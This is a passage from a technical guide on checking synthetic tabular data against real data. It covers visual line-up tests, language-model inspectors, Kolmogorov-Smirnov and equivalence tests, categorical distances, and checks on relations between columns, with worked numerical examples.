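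Buja and colleagues propose a warm-up called the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. In a version for synthetic data, a colleague shows the viewer plots of real samples without saying whether any are synthetic. If the viewer reports something odd in 6 of 20 real plots, a similar report about a synthetic plot is weak evidence of a flaw.

### The line-up

Correll and colleagues' experiment used a method called the *line-up*, which Buja and colleagues modelled on police identity parades. To apply it to a synthetic column:

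1. Draw 19 random samples of real records and one of synthetic records, all the same size.
2. Plot all 20 in the same way and put them in random order.
3. Ask someone who has not seen the synthetic plot to pick the most unusual one.

If the synthetic records came from the same distribution as the real ones, the viewer would pick their plot one time in 20, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05. With $K$ independent viewers, of whom $k$ choose correctly, the p-value is the probability of at least $k$ correct choices by chance:

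$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{K} \binom{K}{i} \left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^i \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-i}$$

The p-value is 0.023 if two out of five choices are correct, and 0.001 if three are. The formula can exaggerate the evidence if everyone sees the same 19 decoys, because the viewers' choices are then not fully independent. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 viewers found the right plot. The formula would give a p-value of about 0.001 for 20 plots, but the paper reports 0.0171.

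The real samples should not overlap, because shared records make them look more alike, which makes the synthetic plot easier to spot. A set of 6,000 real records is enough for 19 separate samples of 300.

Two other line-ups need no real data. Their decoys are shuffled copies of the synthetic data:

| Question | Plot to find | Decoys | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the column look real? | Synthetic values | Real samples | Viewers find it |
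| Do values depend on their order? | Values in generation order | The same values in random order | Viewers find it |
| Are height and weight related? | Synthetic height and weight | The same heights with shuffled weights | Viewers cannot find it |

A pattern in the order of values may be hard to see in a short sequence. Buja and colleagues tried a similar line-up with a bank's daily share returns. They expected readers to struggle to find the real series among shuffled ones when it covered 259 days, but to recognise it over 2,087 days, which included large changes in volatility.

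Any visible clue to which plot is synthetic spoils the test. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) warns against giving the target plot its own colour, and a different number of decimal places could also give it away. Someone who has already seen the synthetic plot may recognise it, so a reviewer working alone can use each line-up only once. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) adds that the reviewer must decide beforehand how to generate the decoys.

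The data may still be flawed if viewers can't find the synthetic plot. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) points out that the result depends on the viewer's eyesight and the design of the plot. Repeating the line-up with a different plot of the same data can help, and *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) does this to compare designs of quantile plot.

### Language models as inspectors

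A language model can read far more records than a person can. In *Amalgam* (2026), a model reads one synthetic record alongside similar real ones and scores its realism from 1 to 5. The researchers also score real records as a baseline. Like any check of single records, this method would miss duplicates.

*LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, June 2026) tested whether language models could recognise synthetic tables, and reported results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In each trial, the prompt contained 20 random rows from a real or synthetic table, and the model had to classify the table as one or the other, with a confidence level and reasons. In some trials, the prompt also included statistics for the whole dataset, such as means and correlations.

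The real data came from two census datasets. Adult has readable values such as "Bachelors", while ACS Census uses number codes. The synthetic versions came from two neural networks, CTGAN and TVAE, and a statistical method called a Gaussian copula. Quota limits and withdrawn models caused more than 90% of the planned Adult trials to fail, leaving 451 valid verdicts across both datasets.

| Dataset and prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
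|---|---|---|
| Adult, with or without statistics | Called 98.3% of tables real | Right on all 50 tables |
| ACS Census, rows only | Called every table synthetic | Right on all 26 tables |
| ACS Census, rows and statistics | Called every table synthetic | Recognised all real tables, but caught none from CTGAN, 25% from TVAE and all from the copula |

Llama was right on 51.9% of the Adult tables, about as often as if it had guessed, since half of the tables were real. Gemini did much better, but it was tested on few tables. By the rule of three, 50 correct answers with no errors are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, and the 25% for TVAE probably means one table out of four. Both models' average confidence was between 82% and 99%, whether or not they were right.

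Two people judged 120 tables each. Their combined score, taken as the lower of their accuracies on real and synthetic tables, was 66.4%. They noticed many of the same faults as Gemini, such as education levels with the wrong numerical code. 4.5% of CTGAN's rows also listed a person as both "Never-married" and "Husband", so a sample of 20 rows had about a 60% chance of including at least one such row.

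A script could check every row for these contradictions. For comparison, the researchers used a logistic regression, which mostly did little better than chance, but it classified one record at a time, while Gemini was given 20 at once. As a simple model, it could also easily miss a broken relationship between two columns.

Gemini may do worse on a private table, because Adult is a famous dataset that some of the models' explanations mentioned by name. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) warns that tests of synthetic data often rely on such well-known tables, which models may have seen in training. *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025) found a similar limit in detectors trained for the task, which worked on new tables only when the subject was similar to that of the training tables.

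None of the synthetic tables in Slokom and colleagues' study came from a language model, either. Records generated by language models seldom break familiar rules about marriage or education, so an inspector that relies on finding such errors may approve the records. Twenty rows are also too few to show most distribution faults. If 10% of patients are exactly 42, a typical sample contains two of them, which looks normal.

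Anyone who uses a model as an inspector should first test it on a random mixture of real and synthetic tables from the same project, and count its errors on each kind separately. Llama gave almost the same answer every time, but a single accuracy figure would have made it look like a weak inspector. The model's reasons may be more useful than its verdicts, because a reviewer can turn each reason into a rule and run it on the whole batch.

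## Comparing one column at a time: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and its alternatives

Nobody can look closely at plots of several hundred columns, and two people may disagree about the same plot. If each column has a number that measures its distance from the reference data, a reviewer can sort the columns and start with the worst. For continuous values, this number usually comes from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. The number is easy to calculate, but researchers often misread it, and some common faults in generated data hardly affect it.

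### The largest gap between two curves

The test starts with the *empirical cumulative distribution* of each sample, which is the share of its values at or below each point $t$. For $n$ real values it is

$$F_n(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} [x_i \le t]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the value is at or below $t$ and 0 if it is not. $G_m(t)$ is the same for the $m$ synthetic values. The test statistic, as *Synthetic Data Blueprint (SDB)* (2025) defines it for synthetic tables, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

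$$D = \max_t |F_n(t) - G_m(t)|$$

Suppose five real patients are aged 23, 31, 38, 46 and 57, and five synthetic ones are 35, 36, 40, 42 and 45. The gap between the two cumulative distributions can change only at these ages, so ten comparisons are enough to find the largest gap.

| Age | Real share at or below | Synthetic share at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 31 | 0.4 | 0 | **0.4** |
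| 35 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 36 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 38 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 42 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 45 | 0.6 | 1.0 | **0.4** |
| 46 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 57 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

$D$ is 0.4. The mean ages are 39 and 39.6, so comparing the means would show almost no difference. The curves separate at both ends because the real ages span 34 years and the synthetic ages span only 10.

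$D$ depends only on the order of the values. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) points out that a transformation that keeps the order, such as taking the logarithm of every income, leaves the result unchanged.

Some studies report $1 - D$ instead, so that a higher score is better. *A Framework for Generating Realistic Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) does this for clinical trial data. The ages above would score 0.6. Because a "KS score" can mean either $D$ or $1 - D$, readers should check which one a study reports.

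### How large a gap chance can produce

If the real and synthetic ages came from the same distribution, all 252 ways of dividing the ten ages into two groups of five would be equally likely, so the exact p-values are easy to list.

| $D$ | Divisions with a gap at least this large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 252 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.008 |

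The gap of 0.4 is therefore not evidence of a difference. With five values on each side, the result is significant at the 5% level only if every synthetic patient is older than every real one, or the reverse. Comparing five values against ten lowers the required gap only to 0.8, according to a table of exact thresholds in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025).

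Software can compute exact p-values for much larger samples. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values*, gives a way to do this without accumulating rounding errors. For large samples an approximation is good enough, and the 5% threshold is

$$D_{0.05} = 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

The factor 1.36 is $\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\alpha/2)}$ at a significance level $\alpha$ of 0.05. The factor rises to 1.63 at 0.01, the level Zhao and colleagues used in their audit of 11 models.

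| Real records | Synthetic records | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 1,297 | 300 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.006 |

The second row would apply to 300 synthetic BankBot records and all 1,297 real ones. With 20 real and 20 synthetic records, a generator could put 20% too many patients below some age and still usually pass. With 100,000 of each, almost any generator fails. For example, if 49% of the real patients and 48% of the synthetic ones are under 50, the p-value is about 0.0001, although few users of the data would care about the difference.

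Gupta and colleagues deal with this by using the formula for equal samples but keeping the threshold between 0.05 and 0.30. The lower limit takes effect at about 1,480 records per sample. From there on, the test applies a fixed tolerance of five percentage points, which is sensible for large tables. With 100 records per sample, however, a column can still pass with a gap of 19 percentage points.

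Their scoring formula is also more generous than it looks. Each measure of a column earns

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\min\left(1, \frac{\text{value}}{\text{threshold}}\right)$$

so one that just reaches its threshold earns 0.5, and one that exceeds it tenfold earns 0.5 as well. The average can't fall below 50%. They describe column scores of 64% to 74% for three generators as acceptable, but on a scale that starts at 50% these are rather poor.

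Another solution is to stop using p-values for single columns. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (Yavo, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) compares continuous columns by their quantiles and by effect sizes, which measure how big a difference is and don't grow with the number of records. The usual effect size is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. For the ten ages it is only about 0.06, so it needs to be used with a measure of spread.

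### Hundreds of columns

The Brighton malware study trained its classifiers on 387 columns. If all of them were continuous and a perfect generator had produced them, on average about $387 \times 0.05 \approx 19$ would still fail the KS test at the 5% level. Related columns tend to fail together, so one batch might have 5 failures and another 50.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 387 columns, the level for each test is $0.05/387 \approx 0.00013$. This raises the factor in the formula from 1.36 to 2.20, and the threshold for comparing 300 records with 1,297 from 0.087 to about 0.14. A perfect generator then has at most a 5% chance of failing on one or more columns.

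The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which Gupta and colleagues use, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the columns it flags, here to $q = 0.05$. The reviewer sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,q$$

and flags that column and all those before it. Take five columns with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are below 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and flags the first three. Bonferroni compares them all with 0.01 and flags only the first.

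These corrections come from research where the researcher hopes to find a significant result, so a stricter threshold is the cautious choice. Someone checking synthetic data usually hopes to find no difference, so a stricter threshold makes it easier to approve a bad batch. With Bonferroni, all 387 columns could be off by 13 percentage points and the batch would still pass. The corrected list is useful for deciding which columns to investigate first, but it is a poor basis for accepting the rest.

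### Assumptions that generated data break

The threshold formula assumes continuous values, independent records and a correct count of both. Generated tables often violate all of this.

Rounded and yes/no values have many ties, unlike continuous values. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) explains that ties make the standard p-values too large, so a column passes too easily. The effect is small for ages in whole years but severe for a yes/no field, where $D$ is the difference between two percentages. Suppose 5% of 1,297 real patients and 12% of 300 synthetic ones had a transfusion. The gap of 0.07 is below the KS threshold of 0.087, yet it is about 4.5 times its standard error and so very unlikely to be due to chance.

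A *permutation test* solves the problem of ties. A script pools the real and synthetic records, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates $D$. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of rounds in which $D$ was at least as large as the original. The test doesn't correct for every violated assumption. In some of the gamma-ray study's simulations, it still gave p-values that were too small.

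Records generated in one response depend on each other. If neighboring values have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further record, 1,000 values give about as precise an estimate of the mean as 333 independent ones. The KS threshold is 0.086 for 333 records against 1,000, but 0.061 for 1,000 against 1,000, so using the usual threshold would reject too many good columns. If a model instead evens out its values, for example by working through all the ages in turn, $D$ is smaller than a random sample would give. With 1,000 independent records a side, $D$ falls below 0.023 only about 5% of the time. Several columns below that level are a warning sign that the model may have evened out its values or produced near-copies of real records, which can also lower $D$.

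Duplicated records inflate the sample size, which makes the p-value too small. Suppose a faulty script writes each of 300 synthetic records to a file four times. For a gap of 0.07 from 1,297 real records, the p-value is 0.18 with a sample size of 300 and 0.004 with 1,200. Removing the copies is correct here. But if a model answers 42 in most of its independent calls, the repeats should be kept, because each is a genuine draw from the model's distribution and removing them would hide the fault.

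*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality measures for medical AI, also lists missing values as a pitfall. If a cleaning script has replaced 10% of the synthetic weights with zero, $D$ is at least 0.10 even when the other weights are perfect. If the script has dropped those records instead, $D$ may be low even though the remaining patients are a biased sample.

### Faults that hardly move D

A generator can lose an entire tail without failing the test. If 2% of real patients are over 80 and no synthetic patient is, the gap between the curves at 80 is only 0.02. Unless the curves differ more elsewhere, that gap becomes significant only with more than 9,000 records in each dataset. Chance gaps are largest in the middle of a distribution, about five times as large at the median as at the 99th percentile. The test uses the same threshold everywhere, so a threshold high enough for the middle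 is far too high for the tails.

Researchers describe this property in contradictory ways. Kwok, Wang and Cheng (2024), in *DEREC-SIMPRO*, chose the test partly because it is sensitive to the centre of a distribution. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, says it is good at finding large discrepancies in the tails. That could be true if someone runs the test on only the extreme records from both datasets, because the tail is then the whole sample. For a complete column, the arithmetic supports Kwok and colleagues.

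The *Anderson-Darling test* gives more weight to the tails, according to the documentation of the *ELKI* (2019) data analysis library. It divides the squared gap at each point along the curve by $H(1-H)$, where $H$ is the share of all records at or below that point, and adds up the results. A gap at the 99th percentile counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap at the median.

Comparing percentiles directly is simpler. Gupta and colleagues use two such checks. The first allows the 5th and 95th percentiles to differ from the real ones by up to 25% of their value. The second divides the difference by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and allows a result of up to 0.20. The heights that GPT-4o generated for the coat prompts show why the second check is better. Their 5th percentile would be about 168 cm instead of 153 cm. This passes the first check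 because it is only 10% too high, but it fails the second because the difference is 1.15 interquartile ranges, almost six times the limit.

The test can also miss a value that the model generates too often. In the earlier example, 60 of 1,000 patients are 42 and the rest are spread evenly from 18 to 89. Compared with an even distribution, this spike raises the cumulative curve by less than five percentage points at age 42, and the shortage at all the other ages partly offsets the rise. $D$ is therefore about 0.03, half the threshold for two samples of 1,000 records.

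A more extreme case is a model that uses only even ages. Half of all real patients then have an age that the model never produces, yet the curves are never more than 0.014 apart. *Similarity of samples and trimming* (2012) points out more generally that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by this measure and still overlap poorly. In its example, the KS test failed to detect the dissimilarity even in large samples.

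### What a p-value above 0.05 does not show

Many studies take a p-value above 0.05 as proof that the synthetic data match the real data. In *Generating Synthetic Clinical Data that Capture Class Imbalanced Distributions*, Kuo, Garcia and colleagues (2022) describe a variable that passes the KS test as realistic and consider it "to have been drawn from the real database". According to *Synthetic Data in Education* (2026), high p-values suggest a close match.

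A large p-value means the data are compatible with identical distributions, but they are usually also compatible with many pairs of distributions that differ. The five real and five synthetic ages have a p-value of 0.87, even though one group has about three times the spread of the other.

A higher p-value doesn't mean a better match, either. Kwok and colleagues compare generators, including one built on the language model GPT-2, and count one as better on a comparison if its p-value is more than 0.333 higher. A perfect generator's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so if two perfect generators had independent p-values, one would count as better in about four out of nine comparisons. Two bad generators could both have p-values near zero, and they would count as equal even if one were much worse. Kwok and colleagues also report a distance, which avoids this problem.

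*Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (Patel, Garg and Cherukuri, 2026) is a clear example of the usual reading. The study had 367,275 real network traffic records and generated 734,550 synthetic ones, using clusters of similar records rather than a language model. The paper reports p-values above 0.05 for most of the seven features and says this confirms that the synthetic data preserve the real distributions.

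With that many records, the test rejects at the 5% level when the gap between the curves exceeds about 0.003. If the researchers tested the full datasets, passing would be impressive because the curves would have to be almost identical. The evidence would be the small gap rather than the p-value, but the paper gives no values of $D$.

There is also reason to doubt that they used the full datasets. They labelled about 10% of the real records as anomalous and deliberately gave the synthetic data a more even balance. If half of the synthetic records were anomalous, an overall gap below 0.003 would require the anomalous and normal records to be within about 0.007 of each other on the same feature, even though the anomalies were selected for their unusual values. The researchers may have compared each class separately or tested a small sample, but they report neither. A small sample would make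 the result nearly meaningless, because testing fewer records can turn a failure into a pass.

The match seems to have been imperfect, since the best classifier was right on 99.8% of real test records after training on real data but on 93.1% after training on synthetic data. If a tenth of the test records were anomalous, a classifier that labeled every record normal would be right on 90%.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, got a similar result and drew the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark tests tools that look for invented citations. Most of its false citations are artificial, so they checked whether these resemble false citations from published papers. They ran KS tests on title length, number of authors and year for nine types of error, and six types passed.

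They write that "failing to reject a null is not accepting it". They had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type. With 40 artificial examples, for instance, the gap would have to reach roughly 0.65 for the test to reject the null with 5 real examples, and 0.37 with 20. Years and author counts also have many ties, which makes the test even easier to pass.

The tests left out a large difference that the same paper reports. Of the real false citations, 79% had errors in more than one field, compared with 13% of those the researchers made by altering a correct citation. Kim and colleagues conclude that answering the question requires an equivalence test on a much larger set of real examples.

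### Testing for equivalence

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least some margin $\theta$, and the data have to provide evidence against it. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, write this as

$$H_0: D(Q,P) \ge \theta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: D(Q,P) < \theta$$

where $Q$ and $P$ are the two distributions and $D$ can be any measure of the distance between them. Drug regulators have long used such tests to decide whether a cheaper version of a medicine works like the original. With this null hypothesis, a small sample fails because it can't prove anything, and a very large sample no longer fails over a trivial difference.

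*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) also uses a margin, but its null hypothesis is that the distance is within the margin. This keeps large samples from failing because of trivial differences, but a small sample can still pass because it provides too little evidence to reject the null hypothesis.

For a single column, a reviewer can build an equivalence test from the KS statistic and the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing ones:

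1. Set the margin before looking at the results. A margin of 0.05 means that, for any age, the shares of real and synthetic patients at or below it may differ by less than five percentage points.
2. Calculate $D$.
3. Draw a new real sample from the real records, with replacement and of the same size. Do the same with the synthetic records, and calculate $D$ for the new pair.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results. The 95th percentile is an upper limit for the true gap.
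5. Accept the column as equivalent only if the upper limit is below the margin.

If the records came from several responses, step 3 should draw whole responses so that the new samples keep the dependence between records. Resampling adds noise to a gap that is already noisy, so the upper limit tends to be too high, which makes the test cautious.

The upper limit can be estimated roughly by hand. It can't be much lower than the ordinary 5% threshold, because resampling would produce gaps of that size even from two identical samples, and it can't be much higher than $D$ plus that threshold. The table applies these bounds to four invented results with a margin of 0.05.

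| Records | $D$ | Ordinary KS test | Upper limit for the gap | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,297 real, 300 synthetic | 0.06 | Passes, p = 0.34 | At least 0.087 | Not shown |
| 5,000 each | 0.01 | Passes, p = 0.96 | At most 0.037 | Yes |
| 20,000 each | 0.03 | Fails, p < 0.001 | At most 0.044 | Yes |
| 20,000 each | 0.10 | Fails, p < 0.001 | Above 0.10 | No |

The two tests disagree in the first and third rows. In the first row, 300 records are too few to show equivalence within such a narrow margin, even if the generator were perfect. With two samples of equal size, a margin of 0.05 requires at least 1,480 records in each, and in practice several times that many.

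These limits apply to the generator, which could produce more records. If only this batch will ever be used, its distribution is known exactly, and only the real data are a sample. Step 3 should then redraw only the real records, which gives a narrower interval.

The margin is the hardest part to justify. One good choice is the difference between two real datasets that users already treat as interchangeable, such as last year's patients and this year's. Liu and Gandy suggest setting the margin from the data, at the smallest difference the test could detect with a chosen probability. This is convenient, but it gives small samples a wide margin, so a pass may mean little in practice.

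Their own tests can compare many columns at once, using maximum mean discrepancy, which the Brighton study plotted, or a related measure. In their experiments, a version based on a normal approximation gave too many false findings of equivalence when the margin was small. The bootstrap version controlled the error rate but was less likely to detect true equivalence.

If the claim is that *every* column is within its margin, the reviewer needs no correction for multiple tests. If even one column is outside its margin, the claim is false, and that column has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

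### Columns of categories

The KS test needs values with an order, which diagnoses and occupations lack. The *chi-square test* can compare the counts of such values in two samples. It uses the same formula as for the digits of invented hashes, but with a sum over every category in both samples, and with expected counts calculated as if each category had the same share in both. Here is an invented column that records how patients were admitted, with the expected counts in brackets.

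| Admission | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 600 (583.3) | 100 (116.7) |
| Urgent | 300 (308.3) | 70 (61.7) |
| Emergency | 100 (108.3) | 30 (21.7) |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

The result is 8.05. Three categories leave two degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 5.99, and the p-value is 0.018.

*Total variation distance*, which Ansari used for favourite numbers, measures the size of the difference:

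$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.60-0.50| + |0.30-0.35| + |0.10-0.15|\right) = 0.10$$

A distance of 0.10 means that one patient in ten would have to change category for the two columns to match. If both samples were ten times smaller with the same shares, the distance would still be 0.10, but the chi-square statistic would fall to 0.8 and the p-value would rise to 0.67. The chi-square test has the same weakness as the KS test: its p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of records. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023) describes a bootstrap test for two categorical samples that, like the procedure for $D$, requires a threshold set in advance.

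Rare categories need separate treatment. Chi-square is unreliable when expected counts are below about five, so analysts usually merge small categories, which can hide that the model never generates some of them. Gupta and colleagues require the synthetic data to include at least half of the categories that each make up less than 1% of the real data. That is reasonable for large batches, but in a batch of 200, a category with a true share of 0.5% would be absent 37% of the time by chance.

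They also lower the significance level of the chi-square test for columns with many categories. With 50 categories, a column fails only if its p-value is below 0.005. The test's degrees of freedom already account for the number of categories, so lowering the significance level as well makes faults harder to detect in the columns where a language model has the most ways to go wrong.

### Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances

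The *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that values would have to move, is easy to calculate for two samples of the same size. The reviewer sorts both and pairs the values in order. The ten ages give

$$W = \frac{|23-35| + |31-36| + |38-40| + |46-42| + |57-45|}{5} = \frac{35}{5} = 7$$

so the average patient would have to change age by seven years. The answer is in the units of the column, which a doctor can judge more easily than a $D$ of 0.4. To compare different columns, the reviewer can divide by the real standard deviation, here 13.2 years, which gives 0.53.

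The Wasserstein distance is sensitive to extreme values. If one weight in a batch of 1,000 is recorded in grams instead of kilograms, as 64,000 instead of 64, that error alone adds about 64 kg to the distance but changes $D$ by at most 0.001. Range checks should therefore come first. Once the gross errors are gone, this sensitivity is useful, because a missing tail affects the distance in proportion to how far the missing values lie from the rest.

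The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares two sets of shares $P$ and $Q$ with their average, $M$:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical shares and 1 for columns with no value in common. For the admissions it is 0.008. Some software, including Python's SciPy library, returns the square root, 0.091 in this example, and uses natural logarithms by default. Readers need to know the logarithm base and whether the square root was taken to interpret a published value.

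The divergence is low even for differences that most people would call large. In the first run by Barr and colleagues, about 50% of synthetic patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of real ones. The divergence for that column is only 0.15, which is within the limit of 0.20 that Gupta and colleagues set. They also set a limit of 0.20 for total variation distance, which the column fails with a score of 0.40. Using the same limit for both measures makes the divergence test much more lenient.

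For continuous columns, total variation and Jensen-Shannon both require bins, and the number of bins affects the result. Gupta and colleagues use 50 bins with equal numbers of records for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With 50 such bins, two samples of 100 records from the same distribution would differ by chance, because each bin would hold only about four records from both samples combined, often split unevenly between them. The total variation distance would average about 0.37, and with 1,000 records per sample it would still be about 0.13. Fewer bins reduce this noise but can hide spikes in the data.

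### Choosing a measure

| Column | Measure to report | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, such as weight | $D$ with its upper limit | 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Continuous, where large errors cost more, such as a drug dose | Wasserstein distance in the column's own units | Range check beforehand |
| Whole numbers, such as age | $D$ for shifts in the distribution | Count of each value, for spikes and gaps |
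| Ordered categories, such as a risk class | $D$ with a permutation test | Share in each class |
| Yes/no or unordered categories | Total variation distance | Rare categories missing from the batch |

Jensen-Shannon is mainly useful for comparison with studies that report it. Total variation answers nearly the same question and is easier to interpret.

As with the plots, comparing two real samples gives a baseline for any of these measures. Each sample should be the same size as the synthetic batch, and if there are enough records, it is better to repeat the comparison a few hundred times. If real samples of 300 patients typically differ by a Wasserstein distance of 1.2 years, a synthetic column at 1.4 years is unremarkable and one at 7 years needs repair. The baseline also includes the effects of ties, bins and rounding, which the standard formulas ignore.

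## Checking how the columns relate to one another

A batch of synthetic patient records can pass every one-column test and still contain very few realistic patients. Suppose one yes/no column records whether a patient has high blood pressure, another records whether the patient takes tablets for it, and each column is "yes" for half of the patients.

| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure and tablets | 48% | 25% |
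| High blood pressure, no tablets | 2% | 25% |
| Tablets, no high blood pressure | 2% | 25% |
| Neither | 48% | 25% |

The two columns agree in 96% of the real records, a correlation of 0.92. In the synthetic records they agree in 50%, a correlation of 0. Each column is half "yes" in both datasets, so tests that check one column at a time will pass. A script that fills in each column separately would produce this fault. Treating the pair as one column with four categories reveals the fault, because the total variation distance between the two datasets is then 0.46.

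### Comparing pairs of columns

A table with $p$ columns has $p(p-1)/2$ pairs, which is 78 for 13 columns and 74,691 for the 387 columns of the Brighton malware study. A script can measure the association in every pair, store the results in a matrix $R$ for each dataset, and subtract one matrix from the other:

$$\Delta_{ij} = |R_{ij}^{\text{real}} - R_{ij}^{\text{synthetic}}|$$

For numbers, the usual measure is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, or the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks and so copes better with extreme values. For categories, *Cramér's V* turns the chi-square statistic of a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns into a score from 0 to 1:

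$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\, c-1)}}$$

Gupta and colleagues also use *normalised mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one column reduces the uncertainty about the other. It can find curved relations that a correlation misses:

$$\text{NMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y)}{\sqrt{H(X)\,H(Y)}}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of a column, and $I$ is the reduction in that uncertainty from knowing the other column. For the real blood pressure data, $V$ is 0.92 and the normalised mutual information is 0.76. Both are 0 for the synthetic data.

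Neither measure shows the direction of a relationship. If the synthetic patients took tablets almost only when they did *not* have high blood pressure, so that the columns disagreed in 96% of records, both scores would be the same as in the real data. The correlation would be -0.92 instead of 0.92, so it is worth calculating for yes/no columns too.

Gupta and colleagues allow a difference of up to 0.15 in each measure, which is much more lenient for mutual information than for correlation. If two balanced yes/no columns have a correlation of 0.4 and the generator removes it, the normalised mutual information falls by only 0.12, which is within the limit.

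The limit of 0.15 is too strict for small samples, however. When two columns are unrelated, the difference between their correlations in two samples of $n$ records has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. With 300 records in each dataset, that is 0.08, so even with a perfect generator, the difference would exceed the limit in about 7% of pairs, or about 13 of the 190 pairs in a table with 20 columns. Comparing two real samples of the same size shows how large the differences normally are.

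The average difference in correlation over all pairs of columns can hide a serious fault. If a generator loses one correlation of 0.92 in a 13-column table and reproduces the rest perfectly, the average difference is only 0.012. A list of the ten worst pairs, which Gupta and colleagues also report, is more useful.

### Relations within groups and among three columns

A correlation is a single number, so a synthetic table can match the real data's correlation and still get the relation between two columns wrong. Suppose older and younger patients stay in hospital equally long on average, but older patients' stays vary much more. Age and length of stay then have almost no correlation, and a synthetic table in which both groups' stays have the same average and vary equally will match that. Comparing the real and synthetic lengths of stay within each age group would reveal the error.

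Gupta and colleagues do this with a KS test in every group and require the average gap to be at most 0.25. A table can pass even if one group is bad. If nine departments have a gap of 0.1 and the tenth has a gap of 1, the average is only 0.19. Small groups are also a problem, because two samples of 20 patients from the same distribution have an average gap of about 0.25 by chance.

Some relations appear only when three columns are considered together. Suppose two conditions each affect half of the patients, independently of each other, and doctors give a drug to patients who have exactly one of them. Any two of these three columns are unrelated. A generator that fills all three at random would match every column and every pair, although half of its patients would break the rule. The *third-order cumulant*, the average product of the three columns' deviations from their means, reveals the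 difference:

$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = E\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big]$$

With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the three-column statistic is -0.125 in the real data and 0 in the synthetic data. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of columns, and 387 columns have about 9.6 million sets of three. Methods that compare whole records don't need to list these sets.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

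*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) starts from a measure of how similar two records are, called a kernel. A common choice is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. The discrepancy compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

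Here $x$ and $x'$ are two real records, and $y$ and $y'$ are two synthetic ones. In the blood pressure example with $\sigma = 1$, two patients who differ in one column have a similarity of 0.61, and two who differ in both have a similarity of 0.37. The average similarity is 0.678 between two real patients, 0.645 between two synthetic ones, and 0.645 between a real and a synthetic patient. The squared discrepancy is therefore $0.678 + 0.645 - 2 \times 0.645 \approx 0.033$.

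The discrepancy is hard to interpret without a p-value. The permutation test described for single columns gives one, with the discrepancy in place of $D$. If the model wrote many records per response, the random regrouping should keep records from the same response together.

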